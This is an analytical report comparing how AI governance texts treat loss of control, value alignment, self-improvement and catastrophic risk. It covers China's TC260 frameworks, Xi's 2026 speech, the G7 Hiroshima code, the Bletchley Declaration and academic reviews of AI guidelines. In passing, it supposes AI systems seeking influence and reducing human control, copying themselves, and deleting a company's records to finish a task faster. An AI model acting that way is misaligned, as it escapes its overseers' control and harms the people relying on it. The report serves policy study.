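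TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided the work and that Alibaba and Huawei, among others, contributed. It describes the deeper treatment of catastrophic risk as one of the main changes.

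Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework adds a governance principle on preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI that requires humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. Its countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Under the framework, developers should test regularly for signs that a model could get out of control. The framework sorts risks into five levels, the highest being "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

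Version 2.0 scores 3 on loss of control and 3 on catastrophic and existential risk. Its score on value alignment remains 3 because the appendix, as China Daily describes it, requires alignment as well as ultimate human control.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, prints passages in both Chinese and English, and their meanings sometimes differ. In Chinese, the new principle calls for strict prevention of 失控风险, "loss-of-control risks", that threaten the survival and development of humanity. The English is less clear because it uses "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger that nobody is managing. Elsewhere the English is stronger, stating that AI "may" undergo sudden leaps in intelligence, while the Chinese text only does not rule out such leaps.

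These leaps are the closest any of the Chinese texts comes to recursive self-improvement. The English version describes the leaps as "enabling" AI to acquire resources and copy itself, while the Chinese version leaves that causal link open. But neither version describes AI systems improving AI systems, so the grade stays at 1.

TC260 also uses 失控 for the loss of control over knowledge about weapons, which is a misuse risk. Counting uses of the word would therefore overstate how often Chinese drafters worry about AI escaping human control.

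Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the CISS glossary entry, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. He proposed that control is lost when a system fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is so broad that it would cover a delivery robot that takes a parcel to the wrong house, even though anyone could switch the robot off.

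Chinese and American specialists have been comparing their definitions of AI risk terms. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) came out of a meeting with the Brookings Institution in Munich that February, where the two sides proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine.

### Diplomatic texts of 2025 and 2026

The foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, ten months after the first framework. One of its principles is "ensuring safety and controllability", and its section on safety covers risk assessment, testing, data security and emergency response. It does not mention loss of control or extreme risk, and scores 1 throughout.

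The warnings about catastrophic risk appear in guidance for Chinese standards bodies and developers rather than in the diplomatic plan, which is evidence against the suspicion that China adopted this language to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer also conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. However, both versions came with an official English translation, so the foreign audience still mattered somewhat.

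Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 brought the two kinds of text closer together. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control", with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted people to shape "the values of AI with humanity's common values", in a passage mostly about respect for different civilisations. A speech is only loosely a principle statement, but this one carries more weight than most because Xi is China's leader. It scores 2 on value alignment and loss of control because he named both but asked for nothing specific enough to check.

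Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI. When Xi raised it in January with the Politburo, the party's leading body, he was talking about future technologies in general.

The chair's statement from the same conference is more concrete about the most capable models. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading AI companies to develop models prudently, build in guardrails and guard against "systemic risks". It also called for global crisis management. The statement scores 2 on catastrophic risk. Participants came from more than 100 countries and international organisations, but a chair's statement has no signatories, so their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with it.

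Loss of control was much less prominent in the programmes that Chinese agencies announced around the time of the speech. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) summarises one covering tiered risk prevention, explainability and the protection of vulnerable groups. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) reports that the economic planning agency's plan covers data, computing power and talent, among other things. The Cyberspace Administration proposed an initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) reports that it covers safety governance throughout an agent's life, but also says a good deal about technical standards and shared infrastructure.

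| Text | Issuer | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Research institute, with universities and companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| National governance principles, 2019 | State expert committee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | State expert committee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Chinese government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
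| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2024 | TC260 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | World AI Conference, through the foreign ministry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Speech in Shanghai, 2026 | Xi | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chair's statement, 2026 | World AI Conference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

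### Whose control?

The grades don't specify who is supposed to control what, and Chinese statements use "control" and "controllable" for at least five relationships, sometimes more than one in the same document.

| Wording | Where | Who would control what |
|---|---|---|
| "Controllability", beside reliability | Beijing and national principles, 2019 | Developers control how their systems behave |
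| A right to stop AI at any time | Ethical norms, 2021 | Users control the system in front of them |
| "Controllability" of generated content | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Companies, following the state's rules, control what AI tells people |
| "Manageable, controllable and traceable" data | Chair's statement, 2026 | Regulators and data holders control data |
| Preventing loss of control that threatens human survival | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Humanity controls AI itself |

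Sheehan and Singer point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. They also describe a fear in the party that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. These two concerns are different, because an AI system can be under human control and still produce content the party bans. If a chatbot gives a student an accurate account of a banned subject, it has done what the student asked and the company can turn it off, but the company has failed to control its content in the way a censor requires.

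Both kinds of control fail if nobody can control an AI system, but only state control fails if the system obeys its users and not the state. TC260's warning about AI competing with humanity for control fits only the first case, so the committee can't have had only censorship in mind.

Arcesati is less sure that China's leaders worry about misalignment in the way AI safety researchers do. She sees one possible sign that they do in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. This is weak evidence, because TC260's first framework listed foreign disruption of the chip supply among AI's inherent risks and put uncontrollable AI under the risks of applications.

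She also cites an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay suggests a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Losing that judgement and power would be close to the passive loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Other specialists offer explanations based on China's interests. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, but that credible leadership requires China to engage with other countries' worries now that its models are approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing is mainly addressing developing countries that fear exclusion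 from the AI economy. In the essay *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What Is AI's Biggest Risk?"), Dong describes China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance.

These motives are plausible, but a government can want influence abroad and also really worry about losing control of its own AI systems. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote a Chinese explainer of version 2.0, considers its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates and says it brought existential risks into policy.

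China's requirements for developers are better evidence than the wording of speeches. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. But Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded it. According to Lu, as of July 2026 China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrated on the safety of applications.

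## What reviews of AI guidelines counted, 2018–2023

The texts described so far are mostly well known or unusually relevant to catastrophic risk, so they may not be typical. Several groups of researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of AI guidelines. Their results suggest that most guidelines leave out AGI and existential risk, but are not enough to work out how many mention either, because the reviewers counted other things. One well-known review also misstates a basic fact about its sample.

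### Superintelligence as a keyword

The earliest of these reviews, from 2018, came closest to measuring the subject. Zeng and colleagues treated AGI and superintelligence together as one of ten topics, and found that most of their 27 lists left it out. They extracted the main text of each list, usually the titles of the principles, and searched it for keywords. For this topic they started with "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence", then used software trained on news articles to find words with similar meanings, stopping at the first one that was obviously off the subject. They counted a list as covering a topic if any of the topic's keywords appeared in it at least once.

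The keyword search is easy to repeat, but it detects references to a kind of system rather than to a danger, so it would also count a company's promise to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Asilomar's principles on existential risk and recursive self-improvement contain none of the three original keywords. The Asilomar list qualifies because principle 23 uses the word "superintelligence".

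The keywords closest to the other risks belonged to broader topics. "Human value" came under humanity, with education and well-being, and "human control" came under safety, with testing and verification. A keyword for self-improvement would have been ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Asilomar list treats self-improvement as a trait of AI systems that calls for caution, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks its researchers to practise it.

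### Eleven principles and eight themes

Jobin and colleagues read their documents instead of searching them for words. They found 84 documents through online collections, Google searches and the references in documents already found, and stopped looking on 23 April 2019. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the documents, and 1,180 of those labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the 1,180 labels under eleven headings, drawing on the ethics literature. Transparency came up in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

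The labels were detailed enough to pick up single clauses. One label under non-maleficence, "non-subversion", is the title of Asilomar's principle 17. But the published totals are for whole headings, so we can't tell how many of the 60 documents on non-maleficence mention existential risk. Under this heading, Jobin and colleagues mainly describe discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. The rarer harms include loss of skills and the danger that technology will outpace regulation. They don't mention extinction, even though the Asilomar list was in their sample. They put value alignment under beneficence, as one way of promoting good, and cite only two documents for it.

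The sample included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and none came from a Chinese issuer. The search ended a month before the Beijing AI Principles were published.

*Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* also groups the contents of guidelines under the same eleven principles. Ienca and Vayena (2020) mapped 116 documents for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and again found no principle common to all of them. The reviews are not fully independent of one another, because they share some categories, many documents and, in the case of the Council of Europe study, two authors.

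Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in 2020. According to the summary by Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team found eight themes. Fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values appeared in 69% each.

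Those last two themes are much wider than loss of control and value alignment, despite their similar names. Human control of technology covers a bank letting rejected borrowers appeal to a member of staff as well as a government's fear that AI will escape human control altogether. Fjeld and colleagues also divided their themes into narrower principles. One of these, consideration of long-term effects, would have included some texts on superintelligence, along with others on the environment or jobs.

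A shared heading can even cover opposite positions. Corrêa and colleagues give a privacy example from the Fjeld study. A 2018 Chinese white paper mentions that AI can gather more information about people than they have agreed to share, while an Indian discussion paper says people should know enough about AI to give real consent.

### A missing row

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines in a table of 22 topics. He ticked a topic if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph. Isolated mentions did not count, unless the guideline was so short that it contained only brief mentions.

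In the accompanying text, Hagendorff wrote that the most striking omission was the danger of a malevolent AGI or of existential threats, which was "not discussed in any of the ethics guidelines". The journal version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), covers one more text, a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute. There he no longer calls the omission striking, but he still writes that the guidelines do not discuss AGI.

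Both statements are wrong. His sample included the Asilomar principles, which name existential risks; the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about AGI; and the Beijing AI Principles, which call for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It also included IEEE's first draft, which has a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

The claim is still wrong under the marking rule. By Hagendorff's count, the Charter has 441 words, the Asilomar list 646 and the Beijing principles 766, so they are short enough for brief mentions to count. The IEEE draft has 40,915 words, but it discusses the subject at length. One could argue that none of the four describes a malevolent AGI, since IEEE's committee worried about badly specified goals rather than malice. That would support part of the 2019 sentence, but not the part about existential threats, and it would not support the 2020 version.

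The mistake is hard to notice because the table has no row for AGI or existential risk. With such a row, a reader who knew the Charter could have seen an empty box in its column and objected. The table marks only four topics for the Charter, fewer than for any other guideline, and Hagendorff summarises the Charter as a few short principles for "the ethical use of AI".

In the 2019 version of the table, a row for AGI would have had at least four ticks, as many as the row for certifying AI products. A reader could easily take the missing row as evidence that AGI never came up, because the table has rows for rarer topics. Only one guideline, for example, gets a tick for the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and low-paid data labelling.

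The true number is probably a little higher. The US government's 2016 report on the future of AI, which was in the sample too, discusses superintelligent general AI and concludes that it should have little effect on current policy. The sample also included the EU experts' guidelines, which Hagendorff dates to 2018. If he used the December draft, its section on long-term concerns should count as well. Six guidelines out of 21 would still be a minority, so the general finding that most guidelines left the subject out holds, but the error makes it look as if all of them did.

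Hagendorff suggested that the supposed silence arose because most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, and "real" experts, unlike outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, generally find the idea of strong AI rather absurd. This explanation doesn't fit the Asilomar list, which several leading AI researchers signed. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paragraph that significant parts of the AI community consider AGI and the associated dangers a likely scenario.

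His more useful explanation concerns privacy, fairness and accountability, which each appear in about 80% of the guidelines. He points out that engineers have already developed technical fixes for these problems or could do so. Drafters may prefer problems they know how to start solving. In 2019, for example, a company could buy or download software to check its hiring program for bias, but nobody offered a similar tool for controlling a superintelligence.

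### Two hundred documents

Corrêa and colleagues assembled the largest sample, 200 documents published between 2014 and 2022. Most came from two existing collections, one run by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the other by Zeng's team. Nearly two-thirds date from 2017 to 2019. Ten researchers divided the documents among themselves and recorded the principles in each. One of them then went through all 200 to classify them consistently.

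This second reading also put each document into one of three classes, according to whether its authors were mainly concerned with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. About 47% were mainly about the short term, 52% were about both, and 2% were mainly about the long term. Corrêa and colleagues give the last figure as 1.5% in their discussion. These figures are consistent with classes of 94, 103 and 3 documents.

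They also report that academic institutions (66%) and non-profits (33%) are the ones that think about the long term. The class has only three documents, so these percentages seem to represent two from universities and one from a non-profit.

The 1.5% excludes the 103 documents that deal with the long term alongside other things, yet Corrêa and colleagues treat it as a sign that AI's long-term impacts get little attention. The Asilomar list, the best-known principle statement that names existential risk, would presumably be among the excluded documents, since most of its principles concern nearer problems.

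Adding the middle category would not help, because its definition includes existential risks but also job losses, environmental sustainability, autonomous weapons, interference in democracy and the need to update education. A ministry's document about retraining lorry drivers over the next 20 years could be placed there without mentioning AGI. A document mostly about bias might also mention extinction once and still count as short-term. The share of the 200 documents that mention existential risk could therefore be a few per cent or close to half.

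The list of principles has a similar problem. Corrêa and colleagues put "human-centeredness" and "alignment" into a single category for the idea that AI should centre on human values and fit them, and they admit that it often works as a "catch-all" for anything people value, including privacy and freedom. Under one guideline they cite, designers should start from people and use their data fairly to build technology that benefits them. A company could follow that guideline with a program that has no goals that need aligning. In another example, IBM wants AI to fit the norms and values of "your user group", which is a modest form of value alignment.

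The method also made rare concerns less likely to get their own category. The team began with a list of principles from earlier reviews and added a new one only if it came up more than ten times and did not fit an existing category. It defined principles as values, goals, commitments or rights that a document supports. Extinction is none of these, so a warning about it would most likely have gone under safety or under beneficence and non-maleficence, as in the earlier reviews.

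| Review | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 27 texts | Humanity | Safety | AGI, if the text uses a keyword | AGI, if the text uses a keyword |
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 texts | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 texts | Promotion of human values | Human control of technology | Safety and security | Safety and security |
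| Hagendorff, 22 texts | No clear row | Human oversight, control, auditing | No clear row | Safety, cybersecurity |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 200 texts | Human-centeredness/alignment | Reliability/safety | Reliability/safety | Beneficence/non-maleficence, or a long-term class |

The table shows the category most likely to cover a clause on each risk, judging by the categories' names and definitions. Only the review by Zeng's team had a separate category for any of these subjects, and that review was also the least sensitive to context.

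All five reviews also give every document equal weight. Microsoft's 75-word list counts for as much as the Recommendation from UNESCO, which has 193 member states. In the sample of 200, IBM has five documents and UNESCO three. These counts can measure how far documents agree in wording, but not how many governments or organizations signed on to them. Since the largest sample ends in 2022, they also miss everything governments wrote after ChatGPT became popular.

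### The argument from speculation

Hagendorff thought drafters had no good reason to neglect topics such as the political abuse of AI and the hidden social and ecological harms of AI systems. But he thought they were justified in leaving out AGI and machine consciousness, because these were "purely speculative".

There is a reasonable case for this, since guidelines have limited space and their readers can only act on systems that exist. Low-paid workers were already labelling training data in 2019, and almost no guideline mentioned them. Drafters who gave a paragraph to superintelligence instead of to those workers would have neglected an actual harm to address a possible one.

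However, guidelines contain many forecasts. Nine of the 22 in Hagendorff's table discuss the future of employment, and he cites a 2013 prediction of job losses when listing the harms of AI. Uncertainty alone therefore can't disqualify a topic. The argument also depends on AGI being much less likely than mass unemployment, or much further away, and experts disagreed about that at the time.

Hagendorff raises a good objection to his own view. He writes that because many researchers took the danger seriously, guidelines could have discussed whether to prohibit certain lines of research. Such a prohibition has to come while the technology is still speculative, because it can't prevent research that is already finished. Zeng and colleagues make a milder version of the point, arguing that long-term planning would let people prepare for potential risks.

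Drafters could also mention AGI and explain why they were setting it aside, as the US report of 2016 did. Readers of that report can see what the government assumed and decide whether the assumption still holds, which they can't do with a guideline that never mentions AGI.

How much the omission mattered depends on whether guidelines change what people do. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in ethically awkward workplace situations. Those who had seen the code of ethics of a large computing association did not answer significantly differently from those who hadn't. But the experiment tested individuals on hypothetical cases, and guidelines can also matter by shaping later laws.

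The argument that catastrophic risk from AI is speculative has weakened considerably since 2020. Chatbots that can write, program and answer questions in almost any field are now ordinary products. In 2023, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction, so the concern is not limited to outsiders. Experts still disagree about how likely extinction is, but developers can now test existing models for some of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. China's TC260 has advised them to do so regularly.

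## The G7 Hiroshima documents and the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

In 2023, governments began to name catastrophic risk and problems of control in joint documents. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Two public letters that spring called for action on the dangers of advanced AI. By early November, the G7 group of large democracies had published a code of conduct for AI developers, and 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

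### Two letters and a summit

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

The FLI open letter quoted Asilomar's principle 20, on managing advanced AI with care, and complained that nobody was doing so. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models, and said that point had come.

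In a note to the letter, the Future of Life Institute cited the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent because they call for systems that pose no unreasonable safety risk. The principles are a weak precedent because they aren't binding, but the note shows how campaigners can use a general safety clause to support a far more demanding request than its drafters probably had in mind.

The second letter was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. Its signers wanted governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

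The extinction statement was much easier for a company to sign than the pause letter, because making something "a global priority" doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. On the four-step scale, the extinction statement scores 2 for existential risk, while the pause letter scores 3 for loss of control.

Politicians noticed the warning about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June that his country would host a summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks it would cover.

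### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published two documents from the Hiroshima AI Process, which it had started that year under Japan's presidency. Only the longer document mentions specific catastrophic risks, though people often treat the two as one text.

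The shorter document is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The topics of its 11 principles include testing, monitoring after release, public reporting, information sharing, security, labelling of AI-generated content, research and data protection. The first principle is that developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life so that it does not pose "unreasonable risks". The G7 built the principles on the OECD's, and this phrase closely resembles the OECD's safety clause.

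The longer document is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It has almost the same 11 headings but more detail under them. Developers should test their systems in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. In designing the tests, they "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk, "as appropriate":

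- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance if AI makes weapons easier to develop or acquire;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- risks to health and safety, including a system's capacity to control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models copying themselves or training other models;
- societal risks, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
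- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community.

The first five items largely follow a list in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American AI companies in July 2023. Several of the most important developers had therefore already accepted the list when the G7 governments adopted it. This made compliance more likely, but it also means the code does not show what the seven governments would have listed on their own.

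Both Hiroshima documents also come close to a prohibition, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that, among other things, undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would rule out some systems altogether. But the G7 included no test for when a risk is substantial, so a developer can decide that its own system is acceptable.

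The code is voluntary, and the G7 presented it as guidance for use while governments worked on more lasting rules. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed both documents and called on developers to commit to the code. They also asked their ministers for a broader policy framework by the end of the year. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the digital ministers endorsed one on 1 December.

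In that package, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extended the guiding principles beyond developers to everyone involved with AI, as far as the principles are relevant to each. The list of seven risks stayed in the code of conduct.

### Copying, training and self-improvement

The clause on copying and training is the closest the G7 came to Asilomar's principle 22, which calls for strict control of systems designed to improve or replicate themselves rapidly. The clause clearly covers self-replication but only partly covers recursive self-improvement.

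A model that trains another model might or might not produce a more capable one. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one, which is usually weaker than the large one, so this practice does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

The G7 code covers each step of recursive self-improvement but doesn't mention that successive models may become more capable, which is what makes the process dangerous. A company could therefore follow the code by checking whether its model can train others, without checking whether or how quickly the resulting models are improving.

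The clause is hard to grade, and a 2 is a compromise. Its request that developers consider the risk when designing tests is specific enough for a 3, but the risk it describes is only part of recursive self-improvement.

The G7 accepted that developers should look for some of the abilities that worry people who think AI may threaten humanity's existence. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* goes too far in interpreting the code as a tacit endorsement of that view. A government might want to know about self-copying software because it could spread like a computer virus, which would be expensive and disruptive without threatening the species. The largest harm whose scale the code specifies affects a city, a field of activity or a community.

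### The frontier paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration

Governments at the British summit agreed on their declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI and its effects on daily life. Its fourth paragraph deals with the most capable systems.

The governments defined the "frontier" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and they also included some narrow systems that could cause harm. For example, a program that can only design proteins might qualify if it could help someone create a toxin.

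Governments could use this definition without taking a view on whether AGI was a realistic prospect, the question that had divided the EU's expert group. It also gave them a separate category for the most capable systems, which the OECD's principles lack.

The Bletchley Declaration named two sources of substantial risk, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A terrorist getting a model's help with a virus would be misuse, since the model does what its user wants. If a model deletes a company's records to finish a task faster, that is an issue of control, because the user never intended it.

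"Issues of control" is weaker than "loss of control". It might refer to a system that nobody can switch off, but also to a chatbot that keeps ignoring an instruction. The reference to alignment narrows the meaning somewhat, to a mismatch between a system's behaviour and what people want from it, which would exclude a hospital computer that crashes.

"Human intent" was probably easier to agree on than "human values". The United States, China and Saudi Arabia have very different ideas about which values a machine should promote, but all three want machines to do as they are told. However, the narrower term does not rule out bad intent. It also leaves out passive loss of control, which can happen even if every system follows instructions.

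The governments attributed these problems partly to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so cannot easily predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. These concerns mainly involve misuse, and the paragraph gives no example of a failure of control.

In the Bletchley Declaration's best-known phrase, the governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. By including "unintentional", the signatories went beyond misuse by terrorists and hostile states and accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. This could still be an ordinary accident, such as a system error that shuts down a power grid in winter.

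The word "potential" does not specify a probability, so ministers with very different forecasts could agree to the sentence, just as signers who also disagreed in their forecasts had accepted Asilomar's principle 21.

The governments end the paragraph by calling a deeper understanding of the risks, and of the actions that might address them, "especially urgent", but they do not call the actions themselves urgent.

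### What the governments asked for

The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. In its most specific request, it encourages them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce potentially harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. A company that released a frontier model and published nothing about its safety plans would clearly not have met this request.

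The governments' own agenda was to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and for each country to develop policies suited to those risks. The policy part is heavily qualified. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches might differ, so a country could follow the agenda without adopting any binding rules. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

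The commitment to shared science led to the most visible result, the *International AI Safety Report*. The report grew out of a proposal Britain made before the summit, that experts from the participating countries compile a regular report on the state of research (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). The agreement was useful partly because countries that disagree about the size of a risk can still want to know more about it.

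### The draft of 16 October

Milligan and Deutsch of Bloomberg saw a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The passages the reporters quoted differ from the final text in several places.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Final text, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
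| Source of that harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Problems of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Importance of misuse and control | The source of the "most significant" frontier risks | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
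| Frontier capabilities or systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Metrics for evaluating models | "clear" | "appropriate" |
| Designing AI to be safe | "must" | "should" |

Most of the changes made the text milder, but "serious" is, if anything, slightly stronger than "significant". The drafters may have just wanted to avoid repeating "significant", which had replaced "dangerous" in the same sentence.

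Removing the clause about influence matters much more. In the draft, governments would have described AI systems that might try to gain power at people's expense, which is the central fear of many AI safety researchers. The final wording fits that fear, but it also fits the view that AI systems have no goals and merely malfunction. The change made the declaration easier to sign, but it also made it harder to tell what the signatories believed.

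It is unclear who asked for the changes. The European Commission wanted the agreement to fit the EU's planned legislation, but Milligan and Deutsch also report that this legislation dealt with advanced systems getting out of control. The Commission therefore had no obvious reason to object to the clause. Some of the softening may have come late, since UK officials still referred to "potentially dangerous" capabilities in the press release for the declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Alternatively, they may have preferred the blunter word for the press.

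### What the declaration leaves out

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction, although Sunak's government organised the summit only months after the statement on extinction risk. It uses the word "catastrophic", which can include extinction, but a government could sign it without believing that AI might cause anything that severe. The governments did not define the word or set a threshold of deaths or damage for it.

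The declaration also doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence, self-improvement or self-replication. The omission of self-replication is slightly odd because the G7 countries and the EU, which all endorsed the declaration, had accepted a clause on it two days earlier. The other governments might have objected to such a clause, or nobody might have proposed one. Milligan and Deutsch quote nothing on the subject from the draft.

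The declaration also sets no limit on development. It does not call for a pause, a licensing system, a ceiling on computing power or a ban on any kind of system, and it lacks even a loose prohibition on unacceptable systems like the G7's. It says that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

These omissions make the declaration very different from the pause letter. A developer could have doubled the size of its models every month without conflicting with the declaration, as long as it tested them and was reasonably open about its plans.

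### Who endorsed the texts

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The main achievement was that both the United States and China took part, because their companies build most of the leading models. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

Attendance was by invitation, so a missing country had not necessarily refused. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa were the four G20 members absent from the list. The declaration had far fewer endorsers than UNESCO's Recommendation, but its text on risk was much more explicit.

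The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the declaration as recognising a "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". This fairly describes the agreement countries expressed by signing, but agreement on practical steps was narrower.

On the second day, leaders discussed cooperation between governments and companies on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists only ten countries and the EU as taking part, along with ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and India had endorsed the declaration a day earlier but are not on the list. They may not have been asked, so their absence is only weak evidence of disagreement.

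Reactions outside government were cautious. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the test would be cooperation on "concrete governance steps", and hoped the next summit would produce agreement on international standards and monitoring. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, doubted that open-source developers working from their basements would be transparent with governments.

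| Text | Endorsed by | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 guiding principles, 2023 | G7 leaders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | G7 leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
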